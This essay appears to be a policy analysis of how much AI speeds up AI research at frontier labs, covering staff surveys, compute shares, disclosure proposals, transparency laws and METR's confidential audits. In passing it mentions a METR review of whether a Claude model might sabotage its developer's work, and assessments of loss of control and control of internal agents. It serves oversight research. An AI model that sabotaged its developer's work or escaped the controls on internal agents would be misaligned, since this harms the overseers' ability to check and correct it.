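Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The company suggested that other developers could publish comparable measurements. They could apply the same scale to their own records, but outsiders can't rate Anthropic's again, because the Slack messages and documents are private and presumably full of methods. People with access could rate a random sample of the tasks without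 seeing Claude's ratings, and the company could publish how often their ratings matched Claude's without revealing the tasks.

When the index came out, Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index can't show how large the speedup is. If every piece of work used to take the same amount of human time, and the 26% that Claude leads now took none, people would finish everything in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because supervision takes time, or higher, because Claude also speeds up the work it doesn't lead.

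Anthropic published compute figures as shares too. In one week in July, about 6% of the compute for AI research went to safety work. Shares like this don't reveal the total, which outsiders would need to estimate how much the company's methods had improved.

### Four times the output, less than twice the pace

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that only direct evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. That evidence included a March poll of 130 research staff. According to a summary by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated about four times the output with Claude Mythos Preview. But when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

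The two findings are compatible if progress depends on compute as well as labour. Suppose that progress rises with the 0.4 power of research labour while compute stays fixed:

$$\frac{\text{new pace}}{\text{old pace}} = \left(\frac{\text{new labour}}{\text{old labour}}\right)^{0.4}$$

If AI lets each researcher do four times as much, the pace is multiplied by $4^{0.4}$, or 1.74. Doubling the pace would require 5.7 times as much labour. The exponent is below 1 because extra researchers, or agents, compete for the same chips and turn to less promising ideas.

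The 0.4 is an assumption, and the answer is quite sensitive to it. The table shows how much faster research would go for three powers and three of the uplift figures Anthropic's staff have given.

| Staff estimate | Power 0.2 | Power 0.4 | Power 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (August 2025) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 times (March 2026) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 12 times (informal polls and interviews, autumn 2026) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

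The first row comes from an earlier study, which The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* summarises. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% productivity gain.

This earlier estimate matters because Anthropic's past pace already included some help from AI. If uplift grew from 1.5 to 4, labour became 2.7 times as productive between the two surveys, not four times. If progress scales with labour to the power of 0.4, it would then be about 1.5 times as fast as in August 2025. A company could therefore report that progress had not doubled even if every respondent had answered accurately. The comparison is rough because the surveys may have used different questions.

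OpenAI's experience in August 2026 offers some support for treating compute as scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, after early evidence that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Over the next week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready, which they would already have been running if chips had been plentiful.

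Human attention is limited as well. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many instead built tools to keep track of agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Reviewing code has become the constraint for programmers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

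Wilmers and colleagues also have better evidence of a real uplift than opinion polls provide. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. This rules out the explanation that the keenest users had always been the most productive. But people may have adopted the tools just as they started work the tools suited, and more code or more processed contracts don't necessarily mean more research.

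### How far to trust staff estimates

People asked about productivity may be thinking of speed, volume or value, and these can differ a great deal. METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR also saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents claimed.

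If Anthropic's respondents had speed in mind and overestimated value in the same proportion, four times the output would be worth 1.9 to 2.7 times as much. Raising that to the power of 0.4 would make progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Part of the gap between speed and value may come from extra work that was hardly worth doing before. In Anthropic's 2025 study, 27% of the work that staff did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. If an engineer has an agent build a chart that two colleagues glance at, output rises but the next model doesn't arrive any sooner. Some extra tasks do matter, such as a test that catches a fault before a long training run.

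Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to help show that automated research did not yet pose a serious risk. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. These objections apply to high estimates as well as low ones.

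Surveys are still useful for tracking change, because a constant bias cancels out when the same people answer the same question twice. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory, and people who believe AI is improving quickly may remember it as less helpful than it was.

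METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the newest estimate of Anthropic's pace, 1.9 times, which doesn't come from a survey. The estimate conflicts less with Anthropic's September finding than it seems to, because METR's interval starts at 1.5 and its assessment ran to late October. An increase that had only just begun might not have counted as sustained in September.

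METR's figure could still be too high. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR says the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or that earlier measurements might have understated Anthropic's past progress, making the recent rise look steeper. If the pace of progress grows as uplift to the power of 0.4, the increase from 1.5-times uplift in 2025 to 12-times uplift in the autumn would predict a pace about 2.3 times the old one. That falls within METR's interval, but the agreement means little, since powers of 0.2 and 0.5 would give 1.5 and 2.8, which also roughly fit.

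### What companies gain from high and low figures

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered these figures, which counts against the idea that competition makes companies hide how much AI is speeding up their research. Neither company revealed a training method by announcing how many agents it runs or how often they succeed, as disclosure theory would predict.

Companies also have reasons to want high figures. Investors pay more for a company whose lead seems likely to grow, and talented researchers may want to work where the agents are best. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic filed confidentially to go public days before a June post in which it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by warning how powerful they are. Some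 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities, which they expected to work against secrecy.

Policy aims can have the same effect, even without a profit motive. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track how close they are to self-improving AI. Anthropic presented its index as information for a world considering a slowdown, and its chief executive had called for one five days earlier. Rapid automation makes both proposals look more urgent. Someone who sincerely believes that AI research is speeding up dangerously may still prefer the measure that shows it most clearly.

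In a risk report, though, a low figure is more convenient, because a company that finds it has passed a danger threshold may have to delay a model or pay for costly safeguards. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report was the opposite of the one Bloomberg describes. METR thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it fully. It later judged that the company's public risk report of August also understated the acceleration. So the same company may favour high figures in a public post and low ones in a safety document, without publishing a false number in either.

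Both September releases included caveats, so they don't read like pure advertising. OpenAI disclosed how often people had to step in and admitted that it couldn't separate the effect of agents from that of extra compute. Anthropic stressed that no part of its AI research had reached full autonomy. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. These caveats make the figures more believable as descriptions of what the companies measured, but they don't show what else the companies measured and left out.

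### Which figures are too high and which too low

Staff estimates of uplift are probably the most inflated of these numbers as measures of acceleration. In the example with a power of 0.4, even an accurate estimate of four times the output would overstate the change in pace by a factor of more than two. Ratios of agent hours to human hours are even less informative, as they can rise just because agents get cheaper to run. The 26% in Anthropic's index may be roughly right, but it could be somewhat too high if written records are biased towards agents or the rater is generous.

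Figures on the limits of agents' abilities are more likely to be too low, because they go out of date. OpenAI's task results covered the period up to July but came out in September, when its researchers may already have been using better models. The finding of no sustained doubling at Anthropic may also have been out of date by the time many people read it. Averages also hide the best cases. An agent that finds a major improvement to a training recipe adds only one success to OpenAI's count of tasks, and OpenAI has a commercial reason not to describe the improvement.

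Company figures also look better because they leave out failures. If a company publishes the time its agents saved but not the time staff wasted on plausible but wrong results, it has reported only part of the agents' effect. An abandoned project may not appear as a failure in any log, because nobody recorded an outcome.

Secrecy makes it harder to correct for any of this. Someone who hears that staff get four times as much done has to guess how much of the extra output is valuable and how strongly progress depends on labour. Suppose the value of the work has risen to between 1.9 and 4 times its earlier level, and the pace of research grows with that value raised to a power between 0.2 and 0.6. The pace could then be anywhere from 1.1 times what it was, which is hardly a change, to 2.3 times.

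Companies could narrow this range with records of how quickly their teams made progress after getting more staff or more chips. If the records showed that the value of the work had risen 2.7 times and the power was between 0.35 and 0.45, the range would shrink to 1.4 to 1.6. But a competitor could use the same records to decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on researchers or chips, so companies have a reason to keep them private.

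## Audits and legal reports: what outsiders can check in confidence

A company can show records that would help competitors to people who have promised not to pass them on. It can also publish a figure too coarse to copy, or wait until the details are out of date. All these arrangements protect its methods, but each leaves the public unable to verify something:

| Arrangement | What a rival could still learn | What the public could not verify |
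|---|---|---|
| Industry average | Roughly how it compares with the others | Which company is fastest |
| Figure relative to the company's own past | Whether the company is speeding up | Whether AI caused the change |
| Details published after a delay | Methods that are still useful by then | The current pace |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Almost nothing, unless it leaks | Almost everything in the report |
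| Audit under a confidentiality agreement | The auditor's conclusions | The evidence behind them |

When only a few companies report, publishing an average protects their figures less than it seems to. Suppose three developers tell a regulator what share of their compute goes to internal research agents, and the regulator publishes the average, 30%. A developer whose own share is 20% can work out that the other two average 35%. An average can also hide how fast the leading company is progressing. If one developer is progressing at twice its old pace and two others at 1.1 times theirs, the average is only 1.4 times.

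A figure relative to the company's own past avoids that problem. Suppose a company reports that better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of 2.5 in one year and 4 in the next. Because such gains multiply, the ratio of the two rates of progress is $\ln 4 / \ln 2.5$, or about 1.5. Outsiders learn that methods improved about 50% faster in the second year, without learning the methods or the company's total compute. A rival that managed only a factor of 2 also learns that the company has methods it lacks.

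Readers can learn little about the present from details published after a delay, but they can use them to detect false claims about the past. If a company gave an auditor a dated copy of its records in 2026 and published the records in 2028, readers could compare them with the company's statements from 2026. The auditor could use the dated copy to check that the company had not changed the records in the meantime.

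### Proposals for disclosure

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list questions that developers should answer about the models they use for privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data. The questions fall into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Most of those about mitigations and governance concern how well a company controls its models, such as who has access or how staff test the safeguards. The answers would reveal little about the pace of research. Four items in the other two categories bear on it more directly:

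| Item | Risk to the company | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on benchmarks relevant to AI research | Mainly the work of running the tests | Report after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first |
| Share of internal inference (the compute spent running models) that goes to these models | Reveals research strategy and may push rivals to race | Publish a normalised summary, or give the figures only to auditors and regulators |
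| How internal models relate to released ones | Could reveal a new training run long before release | Tell auditors and regulators first, then the public after a short delay |
| Tasks, and how long models work without human steering | Reveals workflows and new uses | Publish a general summary and give trusted third parties the details |

Benchmark scores for internal models would help outsiders most, because outsiders could add them to existing trends. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests they suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be close to saturation. Once models score 95% on a test, even a large improvement adds only a few points.

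The share of inference would be harder to interpret, because Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, even when the public can use it too. A company could report a share of 90% without having any unreleased models. A separate figure for unreleased models would fix this, but rivals would also learn more from it.

For companies that won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues put four questions first:

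- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- broadly, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones;
- which safeguards apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

The answer to the second question could alert outsiders to a large gap between internal and public models, but a broad description wouldn't show how quickly the gap was growing. A falling share of human review would suggest that agents were doing more of the work or that people were checking less of it. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, which would have directly measured the disclosure lag for models. They decided that this mattered less than what the models do and how staff monitor them. That ranking is sensible for judging safety but not for measuring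 acceleration.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects, and rate how sensitive each would be to disclose. These six tell outsiders most about acceleration:

| Metric | What it could show | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Productivity uplift, as staff perceive it | Low |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for fixed performance | Pace of progress | Low to moderate |
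| Researchers' use of time | Which work AI has taken over | Low to moderate |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A shift from people to chips | Moderate |
| Division of compute between activities | Growth in the use of internal agents | High |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences the direction of research | High |

The fall in compute needed to reach the same result is the most direct measure of the pace of progress, and it is among the less sensitive metrics. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to publish it willingly, to attract customers and staff, while companies that lag behind may hesitate. The published figures would then make the industry look faster than it is. An industry-wide aggregate would reduce that bias if every company had to contribute. To learn whether people or AI found the better methods, readers would also need some of the more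 sensitive metrics, such as how companies divide their compute.

Chan and colleagues also warn that automation metrics may miss a sudden change. If AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the rest, research can run at most 10 times as fast as before, not counting the time experiments take to run. If AI's share rises to 95%, the limit becomes 20 times, so a rise of five percentage points in the metric could accompany a doubling of the pace. Because companies would collect most of these data themselves, one that feared government intervention could understate its automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could run the surveys or corroborate the results.

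### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models. Charnock and colleagues explain that these developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of internal risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar confidential summaries. In Europe, Measure 7.1 of the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that have signed the code to write model reports describing how a model is used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".

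| Requirement | Main reader | What it would reveal about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: published framework | The public | How the company manages risk, but not its pace |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: quarterly summaries | State officials | Only what the company considers relevant to catastrophic risk |
| SB 53: reports of critical safety incidents | State officials | Nothing directly |
| EU code, Measure 7.1: model reports | The EU's AI Office | Which development work a model does, but not how much time it saves |

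None of these rules requires companies to report their rate of progress. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the scale of possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A company could double its pace of research, conclude that this created no such risk, and send California a truthful summary without mentioning the doubling. A careful company might well discuss acceleration in its assessment, because faster research can bring dangerous capabilities sooner, but it decides how much detail to include.

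The European rule comes closest to the subject, but it may not cover models that a company uses only internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats this as an open question. One argument for coverage is that a company "puts into service" a system when it starts using the system itself. Another is that people in the EU may use the system's output. On the other side, the Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and development work on a model before it reaches the market. Because of the word "solely", a model that runs experiments and also drafts contracts for the legal department might not qualify for the first exemption. Models that a company keeps for its own researchers are the most likely to qualify, and outsiders know least about these.

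Pistillo notes that the Act's code of practice names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. That gives regulators a reason to ask about this ability, though a model can have it even if the company's research has not sped up much.

SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, and an explanation of why research sped up could easily count as one. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later find out whether the redactions hid a method or an embarrassing result.

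SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, chiefly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the Act. An engineer who believes that the company has exaggerated its agents' contribution to research is probably not protected, because an inflated productivity figure is neither. A safety employee who knew that the company had misled the state about a dangerous speed-up would have a much stronger case.

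Companies' own safety policies come closer than these laws to requiring companies to measure the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues quote a threshold in Anthropic's policy about compressing two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. According to thezvi, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

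METR's estimate of 1.9 times uses a later baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that period was already, for illustration, 1.3 times as fast as in 2018–2024, the new pace would be about 2.5 times the threshold's baseline pace. METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the policy may define progress differently. But an auditor with access to the company's data could do this calculation properly and publish one number.

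Other published metrics have no such threshold. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not proposed any value of its productivity or automation figures that would trigger limits. Even if an auditor confirmed every figure, the company would not have to do anything differently.

### What auditors have seen

METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. Because the report concerned sabotage, the review did not estimate research speed.

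A later review came closer to the subject and led to a correction. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five did not at first choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR judged the published statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

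No reader of the public report could have found that mistake. METR also compared Anthropic's public summary of its monitoring for signs of acceleration with the information it had received privately, and found the two generally consistent. But METR had not seen everything. For example, it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from this review, though it didn't, and could veto publication altogether. If companies vetoed unfavourable reviews, the published ones would make the companies look better than they were. Anthropic reduced that risk by letting METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, because people would have asked questions if it had never appeared. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

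An auditor can also work with several competitors at once. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR assessment from May 2026, the first to compare risks from internal deployment across companies. METR had access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An auditor inside all four companies could tell whether one was speeding up much more than the rest, which the companies could not safely show each other.

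METR had much deeper access for its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, lists what Anthropic provided:

- metrics on initial training and reinforcement learning;
- training compute in each area;
- benchmark results for internal models;
- the company's own analyses of acceleration;
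- forecasts for future models;
- interviews.

This time METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

The redactions left some useful facts public. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. The public therefore learned of the oldest model three to four months after its training ended. A competitor gains little from knowing these models exist, since it would expect Anthropic to be training new ones.

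Other conclusions became public with little of the supporting analysis. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. This matters for forecasts because a shortage of compute or human attention could keep a doubled pace from becoming a fourfold one. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes, so readers can't tell how thoroughly METR tested each possible limit, or whether a limit exists that the data didn't show.

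### Whether a private check informs the public

Critics can object that confidential audits only change whom the public has to trust. METR accepts much of this, writing that people must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine them. Another expert with the same documents might have reached a different estimate, and the public cannot check this.

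Published data allow that kind of disagreement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in actual use with 80% success grew far more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company hadn't released anything as detailed. His argument and METR's conclusion may both be right, since they concern different companies and different measures, but outsiders can't reconcile them while Anthropic's evidence is private.

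An auditor can make a published number more credible without revealing the methods behind it. Suppose a company claims to have doubled its pace of research. Readers think the claim is equally likely to be accurate or inflated, and that if it is inflated, the true pace is 1.2 times the old one. Their best estimate is therefore 1.6 times the old pace. If auditors confirm every accurate claim and catch 80% of inflated ones, a confirmed claim has an 83% chance of being accurate, and the estimate rises to about 1.87. If they catch only 20%, it rises to just 1.64. The benefit depends on how good the auditor is and on whether the company shares the evidence that could disprove its claim.

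METR's correction of the staff survey suggests that METR can catch at least some errors. Many people also learned something new from its November assessment, although thezvi thinks the signs had been visible for some time. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Readers who had dismissed that as a company's estimate of its own success now had an independent result of 1.9, with a confidence interval starting at 1.5.

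The assessment made some parts of the result more credible than others. Calculating how quickly benchmark scores rose is fairly mechanical once an auditor has the scores. Deciding how much of the rise to attribute to AI takes judgement, so one auditor's confirmation is worth less there. A second auditor's independent estimate from the same evidence would help readers see how much the answer depends on who is judging.

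*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR does not accept payment for this work, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. METR still needs a company's permission to examine internal data. A company that expects a bad result can decline, and outsiders may not know whether it declined or was never asked. Voluntary audits will therefore tend to cover the companies most confident of a good result. Pressure to disclose could also discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, according to a METR warning cited by Charnock and colleagues.

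More permanent access might reduce these problems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's assessment at Anthropic ran from August to October, so it did not yet provide permanent access. METR has since proposed how developers could work with it to assess misalignment, control of internal agents, and the acceleration of research.

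For measuring acceleration, the terms of access would matter more than where the evaluators are based. If evaluators published the same few measures every quarter, a company couldn't choose to be measured only in good months. The right to report that a company had refused a request would also matter, because readers could then tell a refusal from a request nobody had made.
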